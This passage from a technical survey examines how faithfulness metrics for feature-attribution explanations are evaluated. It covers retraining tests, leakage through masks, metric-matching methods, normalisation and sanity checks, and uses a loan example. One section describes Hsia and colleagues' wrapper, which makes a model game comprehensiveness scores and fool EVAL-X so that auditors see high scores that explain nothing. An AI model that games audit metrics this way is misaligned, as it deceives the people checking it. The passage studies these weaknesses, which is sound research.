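The new models are trained on inputs with gaps, so gaps are no longer unfamiliar inputs for them. On three large image datasets, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) did no better than random rankings and mostly did worse. SmoothGrad did not improve on them. Only two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages squared gradients and one that measures the variance of the gradients, clearly beat random rankings.

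Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained. They argue that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If it doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have contained the same information. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes, more critically, that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the *dataset*.

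Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration supports this criticism. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the answer, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features according to what they regard as the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the four informative features. Hooker and colleagues take this as a success for ROAR.

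Their formula for the data suggests another reading. All 16 features share a strong random disturbance, which nearly drowns out the signal in the informative four. A model fitted to all 16 can use the other 12 to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. Removing those 12 lowers accuracy because the original model was using them for this subtraction. A retrained model learns to cancel the disturbance using the informative four alone. ROAR is right about which features matter for predicting the answer, but the test without retraining may be nearer the truth about which ones the original model relies on.

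*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another problem with ROAR, a persistent bias towards blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a method that did slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, but matched them once its own maps were smoothed. The bias probably arises because neighbouring pixels are similar, so a retrained model can infer scattered missing pixels from those around them, but not a whole missing region. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects, so blurriness may account for part of the win.

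### When the gaps give away the answer

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the new model can learn from which pixels were removed. Suppose a classifier predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, so ROAR blanks out the left side of some pictures and the right side of others. The new model can then predict the correct side from the position of the blank, without using the object. Accuracy stays high, so the explanation gets a bad score.

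Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They found that the leak is large on real data. They trained a network only on masks, the black-and-white patterns that show which pixels an explanation selected. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, this network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

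Their analysis splits what a retrained model can learn into three terms. Let $C$ be the correct class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image, and let $I$ measure how much one thing reveals about another:

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who had already seen the altered image, and it can cancel the second if the mask is well hidden. But if every missing pixel has the same colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and all the mask's information counts towards the score.

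This casts some doubt on the finding that popular methods do worse than random. Unlike a random mask, a mask from a real method usually reveals something about the class, so ROAR with a constant colour puts every real method at a disadvantage to the random one. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains on Hooker and colleagues' datasets.

Rong and colleagues fix the leak by hiding the mask. They fill each missing pixel with an average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct ones twice as much as the diagonal ones, and add a little noise. If neighbours are missing too, they solve for all the missing pixels together. They then compare how eight methods rank with this filling and with a constant colour.

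| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Neighbour filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

(The values are rank correlations on CIFAR-10.)

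Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it now hardly changed the ranking. Their test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), takes less than 1% of the time ROAR takes. It also avoids the main objection to ROAR because it tests the original model.

The gains in consistency are impressive, but fixing the leak is unlikely to explain all of them. The leak depends on a model learning to read masks during retraining, yet the two removal orders disagreed just as badly without retraining. Neighbour filling probably also helps by making the images less peculiar, but it does this by putting information back. Directly neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 images have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging them often restores much of what the metric was supposed to remove, a milder form of the problem with the husky's snow. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD too. A correlation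 of 0.58 also leaves considerable disagreement, although Rong and colleagues suggest that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since some methods might be especially good at spotting irrelevant pixels.

### Training the model to expect gaps

Hase and colleagues prefer to prevent the problem during the original training. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same correct answer but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. The model learns from these copies how to respond to missing words, so its responses are no longer arbitrary results of its starting weights. Training this way lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets.

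This has two advantages over ROAR. The metric tests the model that the developer deploys, and it can score a single explanation, such as the one in the loan applicant's letter, whereas ROAR can only score a method over a whole dataset. But the developer has to plan ahead and accept a slightly less accurate model, and an outsider can't use this repair to audit a finished model. Random gaps may also differ from the gaps created when testing an explanation, and Hase and colleagues don't claim to eliminate the influence of chance completely.

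Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, adapt the idea to finished models. They make a copy of the model and train it a little further on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fraction $\beta$ of the whole. To score an explanation that names $s$ of the input's $d$ features, they remove a random share of the named features equal to

$$\min\Big(\alpha, \frac{\beta d}{s}\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share they would ideally remove. Suppose an explanation names 400 of 1,000 pixels, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Half of the named pixels would be 200, but the copy has only practised with up to 100 missing, so the metric removes 100.

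To test the metric, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to explanations from standard methods and checked whether the metric ranked the noisier versions lower. A later section covers whether noise always makes an explanation less faithful. The table shows results for image data when the metric removes important features. A score of −1 means the ranking was perfect, and 1 means it was exactly backwards. R-Fidelity is an earlier metric that also removes only a random share of the named features but doesn't train the model further.

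| Explanations and data | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the second row, ROAR ranked the explanations in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order, which should concern anyone who has relied on it. F-Fidelity did best there but was still some way from −1. In the other two rows, R-Fidelity was already perfect, so most of the benefit came from removing less, and the extra training added nothing. On two text datasets, plain removal did about as well as either repair at individual removal levels, which suggests that the problem is worse for images.

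Zheng and colleagues use the same copy for every explanation method, so no method's masks can leak the answer during training. But the copy is still a different model from the one that produced the explanation, so the scores may not reflect faithfulness to the original model. Hase and colleagues had raised this objection to an earlier metric that used a separate evaluator model. Light further training presumably keeps the copy closer to the original than training from scratch would, but someone would need to check this for the model in question.

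### What a better replacement would leave unsolved

Recent work identifies problems that no choice of baseline would fix. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* points out that insertion and deletion measure only the model's output. The model might give an altered image a high score for "dog" through different internal computation from that used on the original photograph, and neither metric would detect the difference. The paper therefore also examines the internal computation when it optimises maps directly for the insertion score.

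Two methods for explaining text may distribute their attribution scores differently, so that the same removal procedure destroys more of the text for one than for the other. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that existing metrics may unfairly penalise methods for this, and corrects the faithfulness scores of language-model explanations for the amount of information each method is expected to lose.

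*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) accepts that any way of altering the input biases the evaluation, and treats its own scores as measures of faithfulness under one particular protocol for images. This claim is modest, but it means the protocol has to be justified. The lender can do that fairly easily, because its letter has to explain precisely how the declined applicant differs from the reference applicant. The lender should still check that changing one or two factors doesn't create an applicant unlike any in its records, such as one with a late fee and no missed payment. It is much harder to say what should replace a missing patch of a photograph.

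## Can an explanation score well without being faithful?

One of the lender's two letters comes from removing one factor at a time, so it gets a perfect score on any metric that also changes one factor at a time, whatever the model is.

### When the method and the metric do the same thing

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) proves two results of this kind. The first is about a metric that measures the rank correlation between words' attributions and how far the model's score falls when each word is deleted separately. Occlusion defines a word's attribution as that fall, so its correlation is always 1. In the paper's experiment, LIME got 0.53 and SHAP 0.37.

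The other metric deletes only the top-ranked word and checks whether the model's decision changes. No method can beat occlusion here either, because it ranks first the word whose loss lowers the score most. (This holds with two classes. With three or more, a smaller fall can change the decision if all the lost probability goes to one rival class.)

Methods that don't remove features can have the same advantage on other tests. Sarpong and Commey list a metric that checks whether attributions add up correctly, and attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients always do.

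Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that every removal metric is itself an attribution method, since it judges the importance of some words by removing them. A high score would then show only that two attribution methods agree. To demonstrate this, they explained a model that classifies sentences from film reviews, using three methods:

- leave-one-out, which is occlusion by deleting a word
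- Marg, which swaps a word for alternatives that the language model BERT predicts in its place, and averages the results
- HEDGE, which judges a group of words by blanking out the rest of the sentence

| Test (AOPC, higher is better) | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace them with words from BERT | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
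| Blank out the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it, although Marg's lead is narrow. The last test also measures something different from the other two, because it keeps the important words instead of removing them. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, because feature removal is central to both occlusion-based explanations and their evaluation, as Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) point out in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*.

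Ju and colleagues go too far in concluding that nobody should use such tests to compare methods. If a user wants to know what happens when words are removed, it is good for a method to agree with a direct measurement of that. But it is a mistake to treat the score as independent evidence for the method.

### Searching for the highest score

If a metric does measure faithfulness, there is little point in inventing methods and then testing them, because one could search directly for the explanation with the highest score. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) suggests using the best-scoring order of pixels as a reference for other methods, and notes that this order is itself a valid explanation. Hase and colleagues searched for the highest-scoring set of words at each of several lengths.

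Zhou and Shah search for a complete ranking. Their target is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, with each averaged over every cut-off. The sentences in their data average 19 words, and 19 words have about 120 quadrillion possible rankings, so they use a shortcut called beam search:

1. Try each word in first place and score these one-word rankings.
2. Keep the best $B$ of them.
3. Extend each survivor with every remaining word, and again keep the best $B$.
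4. Repeat until the rankings include every word, then take the best one.

This works because the target is a sum with one term per cut-off, and each term depends only on which words rank above that cut-off. The search can therefore score an unfinished ranking.

For the loan model, with comprehensiveness as the target and $B = 1$, removing either history or utilisation lowers the score most, so one of them goes first. If history goes first, removing utilisation then lowers the score no further, so utilisation goes last. The final order is history, delinquency, inquiries, utilisation. The average fall over the four steps is 7.5, which no other order exceeds, compared with 6.875 for the Shapley ranking and 6.125 for one-at-a-time removal.

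On real sentences, the search also beat every standard method on its target:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Share of words deleted before the decision changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 39.6% |
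| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 54.5% |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% |

The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence with $B = 100$, slightly less than LIME. With $B = 1$ it took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME on the target.

The last column shows a metric that the search did not optimise, although it also involves deleting words in order. On the two single-word metrics where occlusion scores best, the search did slightly or somewhat worse than LIME. Zhou and Shah also worried that the search might pick words that matter only in one odd fragment of a sentence. If so, small random changes to the ranking should sharply lower its scores. Its scores fell a little faster than those of other methods but stayed the highest on comprehensiveness.

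### Training a network to score well

Beam search is impractical for a photograph with 50,176 pixels. Møller and colleagues instead train a second network, called Ra-NEM, to produce the whole ranking at once. For each training image:

1. The second network gives every pixel a number, $a$.
2. The procedure adds random noise $g$ to these numbers, picks a random $k$, and keeps the $k$ pixels with the highest totals.
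3. It replaces all the other pixels with black, a blurred copy or noise.
4. It runs the original model on the result and adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the original class.

In symbols, the second network minimises

$$\ell = -f(x_{+S}), \qquad S = \text{top}_k(a + g)$$

Averaging $f(x_{+S})$ over all values of $k$ gives the area under the insertion curve, so a lower loss means a better insertion score. Each pixel is either included or excluded, which leaves no useful gradient for training, so Møller and colleagues use the gradient of a smooth approximation instead.

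The training doesn't directly target deletion in its usual form, because their formulas delete the *least* important pixels first.

They tested Ra-NEM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, scoring each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt, a related method) |
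| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM's leads over RISE on ResNet50 and over integrated gradients on the transformer did not reach the strict significance level that Møller and colleagues used. On VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth. They suspect this is because the trained network predicts an explanation without testing changes to that particular image, so it sometimes focuses on the wrong area.

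Ra-NEM did well on other criteria. Its maps changed less on average than any other method's when the researchers added slight noise to the image. With Ra-NEM's maps, blacking out 17% of the image was enough to change ResNet50's decision, compared with 24% for RISE. Ra-NEM also took 0.004 seconds per image, while RISE took almost 13.

However, the size of Ra-NEM's lead depends on the replacement. On ConvNeXt, it beat RISE by 0.20 with black pixels and by 0.06 with blurring. It stayed ahead with all three replacements, but it had been trained on all three.

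### Two readings of the same result

If faithfulness is just what comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure, then the rankings found by search are the best explanations available, and there is no reason to use LIME. Zhou and Shah lean toward this view and recommend their search to practitioners.

If the metrics are instead proxies for something else, optimising them could widen the gap between the score and what it stands for. This is Goodhart's law, which says a measure stops being a good measure when people aim for it.

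Zhou and Shah's results contain some evidence of a gap between scoring well and being faithful. They altered the training data so that a model had to rely on sentences they had planted in the text. When they planted sentences in only one class, the search did best, with 92% of the planted words in its top ranks against 84% for LIME. When they planted sentences in both classes, the search found 67%, LIME 72% and the plain gradient 70%. The last planted word was 64% of the way down the search's ranking but only 37% of the way down the gradient's, even though the gradient had the worst comprehensiveness of any real method.

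Zhou and Shah suggest that this happens because deleting a planted sentence from a positive review doesn't create the sentence that marks a negative one, so the metric never tests the contrast the model learned. Planted clues have their own problems, but here they show that one method can score better than another while describing the model less faithfully.

The searched ranking for the loan has a similar flaw. History and utilisation play identical roles in the model, but the search put one first and the other last. The ranking correctly shows how to lower the score quickly, because fixing one makes fixing the other pointless, but it is badly misleading as a list of what mattered to the decision.

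Zhou and Shah also point out that anyone can turn an explanation method into a metric by scoring explanations on how closely they match that method's output. LIME would get a perfect score on the LIME metric, but nobody would take this as evidence for LIME. A removal metric is better only to the extent that people have an independent reason to care about removal.

### Raising the score without changing the explanation

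*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) changes the model while keeping the explanation the same. In its example, a model is 70% confident that a short film review is positive, and 40% confident after someone deletes the rationale, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the model's confidence fell to zero whenever a rationale was missing, comprehensiveness would be 0.7, the highest possible value for this review. Users would notice no difference, because they only submit complete reviews.

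To achieve this, Hsia and colleagues train a second network to recognise whether a text is complete, a rationale alone or the remainder without its rationale. For the incomplete texts, it also identifies the class that the model had predicted. They then wrap the original model in these rules:

- If the text is complete, return the original model's answer.
- If it is a rationale for some class, return a probability of 1 for that class.
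- If it is the remainder, return a probability of 0 for that class.

The rationales are the top 10% of tokens, and neither they nor the remainders look like ordinary writing. This is the same out-of-distribution problem, except that someone is exploiting it on purpose. On the film-review data, the second network classified texts correctly 85% to 94% of the time, depending on the explanation method.

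| Explanation | Film reviews, original model | Film reviews, wrapped model | Yes/no questions, original model | Yes/no questions, wrapped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

(All values are comprehensiveness.)

The wrapped models performed exactly as well as the originals on both tasks. But random words used as an explanation of a wrapped model scored far higher than LIME's explanation of the original. Sufficiency improved much less, by an average of 0.05 on film reviews. The original model's average confidence was already 86% on rationales alone, which left little room to raise it, while its 78% average on the remainders could fall much further.

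The wrapped model does depend on the rationale in this way, as a defender of the metric could point out, but only in texts that nobody except an evaluator would submit. This dependence does nothing to explain why the model called a complete review positive.

The trick also requires someone to build the wrapper, so it poses little risk to a researcher comparing methods on her own model, but an auditor who can only query a supplier's model can't easily rule it out. The supplier might not even need a wrapper. Faithfulness metrics have at least three settings to choose, as *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) notes, and some choices will produce better scores than others.

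Hsia and colleagues also cheated EVAL-X, a metric that Jethani and colleagues designed to resist cheating. EVAL-X gives the rationale to a separate model trained to classify texts with random parts missing. This is meant to catch rationales that merely encode the answer, such as a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". The separate model is unlikely to have learned to associate a comma with a negative review, so its accuracy should drop.

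The successful cheat was to take the model's answer and highlight the words in the review that are most typical of that class. Given ten highlighted words, the separate model was 83.7% accurate, compared with 92.5% for the original model on complete reviews, which was a small enough drop to pass the test. Given 100 words, it reached 92.4%. These rationales would look sensible to most readers, but they use nothing from the original model except its answer.

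At least one test of written explanations is even easier to game. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proves that the test gives a perfect score to a model that answers at random and repeats the entire input as its explanation for each answer.

### Why scores from different models don't compare

Even with honest models, a higher score need not mean a better explanation. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models:

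$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Every feature equals 1, so both models output 1, and the correct ranking orders the features by weight. For $f_1$, removing features in that order lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$, the output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.90. Both rankings are correct, but the second scores higher because its model relies mostly on one feature.

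Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest scores that any ranking could get for the same model and input:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

For linear models like these, the reverse of the correct order gives the lowest score, which is 0.50 for $f_1$ and 0.35 for $f_2$. Both correct rankings now get 1. Suppose a faulty explanation of $f_2$ puts $x_4$ above $x_3$, so it gets the most important feature wrong. The falls are 0.2, 0.9, 1 and 1, which average 0.775. This is higher than the 0.75 for the perfect explanation of $f_1$. Normalising gives

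$$\frac{0.775 - 0.35}{0.90 - 0.35} \approx 0.77$$

and puts the two explanations in the right order.

Interactions between features can give two models score ranges that don't overlap. Edin and colleagues compare a model that needs *either* feature in each of two pairs with one that needs *both*. Scores run from 0.325 to 0.6 for the first model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the second, so the best possible ranking for the first model scores below the worst possible ranking for the second.

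The highest attainable score also differs between real models. On short restaurant and business reviews, it averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading conferences that compare unnormalised scores across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues.

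Normalising scores affects comparisons between methods on a single model less than comparisons between models. For one input, it can't change which method scores higher, because it shifts and stretches all the scores equally. It can change the ranking when scores are averaged over many inputs, since each input has its own limits, but usually not by much. Across five datasets, the correlation between rankings before and after normalising was 0.81 to 0.99 for methods and 0.25 to 1.0 for models.

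Finding the highest and lowest scores takes two runs of a beam search like Zhou and Shah's, one for each limit. An evaluator who uses these limits to normalise scores has therefore already found the ranking that the metric rates best. The search took about a minute for a 100-word text on a powerful chip, although models trained on one news dataset needed a search 200 times as wide.

Normalising probably wouldn't expose Hsia and colleagues' wrapper. The wrapper pushes comprehensiveness close to the highest value the model's confidence allows, so the normalised score would also be close to 1.

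### What a high score entitles the lender to say

For the loan applicant, the average fall ranges from 6 for the worst order to 7.5 for the best. One-at-a-time removal averages 6.125, which gives it a normalised score of 0.08, compared with 0.58 for the Shapley ranking and 1 for the searched ranking. Yet removal exactly predicts the effect of making any one change to this applicant, so a low score doesn't show that an explanation is wrong about everything.

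The perfect score does show that, in this model and with this reference applicant, no other order of changes would bring the applicant's score down faster on average. This holds even though the search optimized for that result, because the metric measures it directly.

The lender can't say that utilisation mattered least to the refusal just because the search ranked it last. If history and utilisation were swapped in the ranking, the score would still be 1, but the lender would then tell the applicant in the letter that her credit history mattered least.

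## How can a metric be tested when the right explanation is unknown?

Even with a perfect comprehensiveness score, the lender didn't know which factors mattered to the refusal. Ideally, researchers would test whether a metric measures faithfulness, or only something close to it, on explanations whose faithfulness is already clear. Such explanations are scarce, so researchers instead use pairs of explanations in which one is very probably better, changes that should affect a metric's score, or models built to work in a known way.

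### Beating random explanations

Chan and colleagues need to know only which of two explanations is better. They define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it scores the more faithful one higher:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

$u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ really is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ scores $u$ as more faithful.

To make each pair, they pick a text at random and explain the model's output with a randomly chosen method: LIME, occlusion, or one of two versions of either the gradient method or integrated gradients. The other explanation in the pair gives every word a random number between 0 and 1. They then count how often the metric rates the real explanation as more faithful. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and classifier. There were three datasets, two of film reviews and one of news, and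 two classifiers, the language model BERT and a smaller convolutional network.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Average runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (restore words from the least important up, and correlate attributions with the probability) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
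| Share of words deleted before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Correlation between attributions and the effect of deleting each word | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest diagnosticity and need few runs of the model. But even comprehensiveness fails to pick the real explanation over pure noise in about a quarter of the pairs, compared with half for random guessing.

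The 8.1% is so low mostly because the metric usually gives both explanations the same score. It scores each explanation 1 or 0 depending on whether deleting a single word changes the model's decision, which rarely happens. In earlier work that Chan and colleagues cite, the decision changed at most 14% of the time. Most pairs therefore tie at 0, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. If ties were broken at random, the metric would reach at most 54%, and only if it never scored the random explanation higher. This makes it nearly useless for judging one pair, although a small advantage could still show up in an average over thousands of texts.

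### When the random explanation might be better

These percentages depend on the assumption that the real explanations are more faithful than the random ones. Chan and colleagues argue that this is highly likely because only the real explanations are computed from the model. They also prove that if the assumption is wrong for a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs, the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$. They presume that $\varepsilon$ is small but don't measure it. Comprehensiveness leads sufficiency by 3.1 percentage points on BERT, so if the assumption were wrong for a little over 3% of the pairs, the true order could be the reverse.

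Hooker and colleagues' retraining test gives some reason to worry about this, because several popular methods did no better than random rankings. The leak through the masks may explain part of that result.

The loan model shows how a real method can score worse than most random rankings without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the metric is the average fall in the applicant's score, with one more factor removed at each step. One-at-a-time removal ranks the two interacting factors first and averages 6.125. Of the 24 possible orders, 20 average more than this, two average less, and two average the same, so the removal ranking would beat a random one only one time in 12. Under diagnosticity, this result would count against the metric. But the removal attribution was built for single changes, so someone who cares about removing several factors could just as well fault the ranking.

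Tests that add noise to explanations, like the one Zheng and colleagues used for F-Fidelity, have the same weakness. If noise swaps utilisation and delinquency in the removal ranking, the average fall rises from 6.125 to 6.875. Noise reliably makes an explanation worse only if it was good to begin with, which is usually what people are trying to find out.

High diagnosticity may also partly reflect the resemblance between metrics and methods that Ju and colleagues found, since occlusion and LIME delete words too.

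Even without these problems, beating random numbers is a low bar. Even the absurd metric that scores explanations by their resemblance to LIME might have excellent diagnosticity, because LIME's rankings partly agree with those of other methods. Someone choosing between LIME and SHAP needs a metric that can rank two serious methods, and pairs with a random member don't test for that. (Researchers have since applied diagnosticity to written explanations, which a later section covers.)

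### Checking how a metric reacts

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a framework for testing a metric without having to say which explanation is better. It checks whether the metric's scores stay much the same after a minor disturbance and change a lot after a disruptive one. The disturbance is either noise in the image or random multipliers on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A disturbance is minor if the model still predicts the same class and disruptive if the prediction changes.

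The overall score averages four numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\text{MC} = \frac{p_{\text{minor}} + (1 - p_{\text{disruptive}}) + r + w}{4}$$

Each $p$ is an average p-value from a statistical test of whether the metric's scores differ before and after the disturbance. A high $p$ means the test found little difference. The term $r$ is the share of explanation methods that keep their rank after a minor disturbance, and $w$ is the share of scores that get worse after a disruptive one.

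Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics, including some that don't measure faithfulness, and none scored close to 1. The table shows four of their results for ImageNet.

| Metric | Overall score | Ranks kept, noise in image | Ranks kept, noise in model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping (a close relative of deletion) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Weight randomisation | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Complexity | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
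| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The researchers compared three explanation methods on ImageNet. If the methods were ranked at random, each would keep its rank a third of the time. The rankings from faithfulness correlation were therefore about as stable under a barely visible disturbance as random rankings would be. This is strong evidence against using that metric, at least with these settings, to rank methods on a single large image.

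Complexity kept every rank, but it measures only how spread out an attribution is, without running the model, so it would give the same score to a faithful explanation and a scrambled copy of it. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable metric may not be valid, and they advise against replacing faithfulness metrics with more stable ones that reveal less about the model.

The overall score is harder to interpret than the ranks. If a metric's scores vary randomly without drifting up or down, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. Most of the ten metrics got about 0.5 here, so the overall score can penalize a metric for not drifting, which is the desired result.

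The test with disrupted models is also debatable. MetaQuantus produces a new explanation for the disrupted model and scores it against that same model. A good method might explain the disrupted model as faithfully as the original, in which case a good faithfulness metric shouldn't give the new explanation a lower score.

### Scrambling the model's weights

A more natural way to test the explanation itself is to disrupt the model severely. If someone replaces all of a network's learned parameters with random numbers, the explanation of its output should change, whatever the right explanation was. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two checks on attributions for images.

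The weight randomisation test scrambled a trained network's weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared the new saliency maps with the original. The label randomisation test shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test badly, since its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random, as an edge detector's would. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several rounds of randomization, but the positive and negative values had changed so much that the rank correlation with the original maps fell to about zero.

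These results made the checks popular, but other researchers soon disputed how to interpret them. One objection is that the verdict depends partly on how researchers prepare the maps. Integrated gradients fails if the comparison ignores the signs of the values in the maps and passes if it includes them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to the scrambling.

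Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and faithful maps of the two would look alike. They therefore designed tasks in which the maps ought to differ. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed, as the plain gradient did. The evidence is mainly example maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation's output can depend on the model.

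Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the check can pass bad methods and fail good ones. A method that returns fresh random noise each time gets an almost perfect score, because two sets of random noise are unrelated. The check therefore favours noisy methods, including the gradient, which is noisy in deep networks.

A faithful method's explanation may rightly change little when some of a network's layers are scrambled. A network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers and $g$ the upper ones. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, the whole network can't respond to it either, whatever happens to $g$. In one photograph of a fish, for example, the surface of the lake was unimportant both before and after the upper layers were scrambled. Some networks also have connections that bypass layers, so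 scrambling one layer may leave the output largely unchanged.

Binder and colleagues started from a case where weight randomisation and a faithfulness metric gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient and integrated gradients on weight randomisation, but substantially better when they replaced important patches with blurred ones. Replacing patches has the same problems as any removal metric, so this result doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is faithful, but it does mean that weight randomisation alone isn't enough to choose a method.

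Recent papers use the check more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three fully connected layers of an image classifier and found that maps from SplitLRP, one of its own methods, hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The paper cites Binder and colleagues and treats the check as one diagnostic among others. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient. That seems right when all the weights are random and the task gives the trained and randomized networks different things to respond to, but "necessary" is too strong when only some of the layers are scrambled.

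### What the data contain and what the model uses

Researchers can approximate the right explanation by controlling the data. For example, they might generate images in which only the foreground determines the class, and mark an explanation wrong if it highlights the background. But the model may still use the background, so this test could mark a faithful explanation wrong.

Lee and colleagues had this problem with shapes on textured backgrounds, where there was no link between background and shape. Three attribution methods put about 95% of the attribution on the shape for a convolutional network, but only about 70% for a vision transformer. The methods may work less well on transformers, but Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer really was using more of the background. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

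A map that highlights the expected object proves little either, because, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, the network may be using something else.

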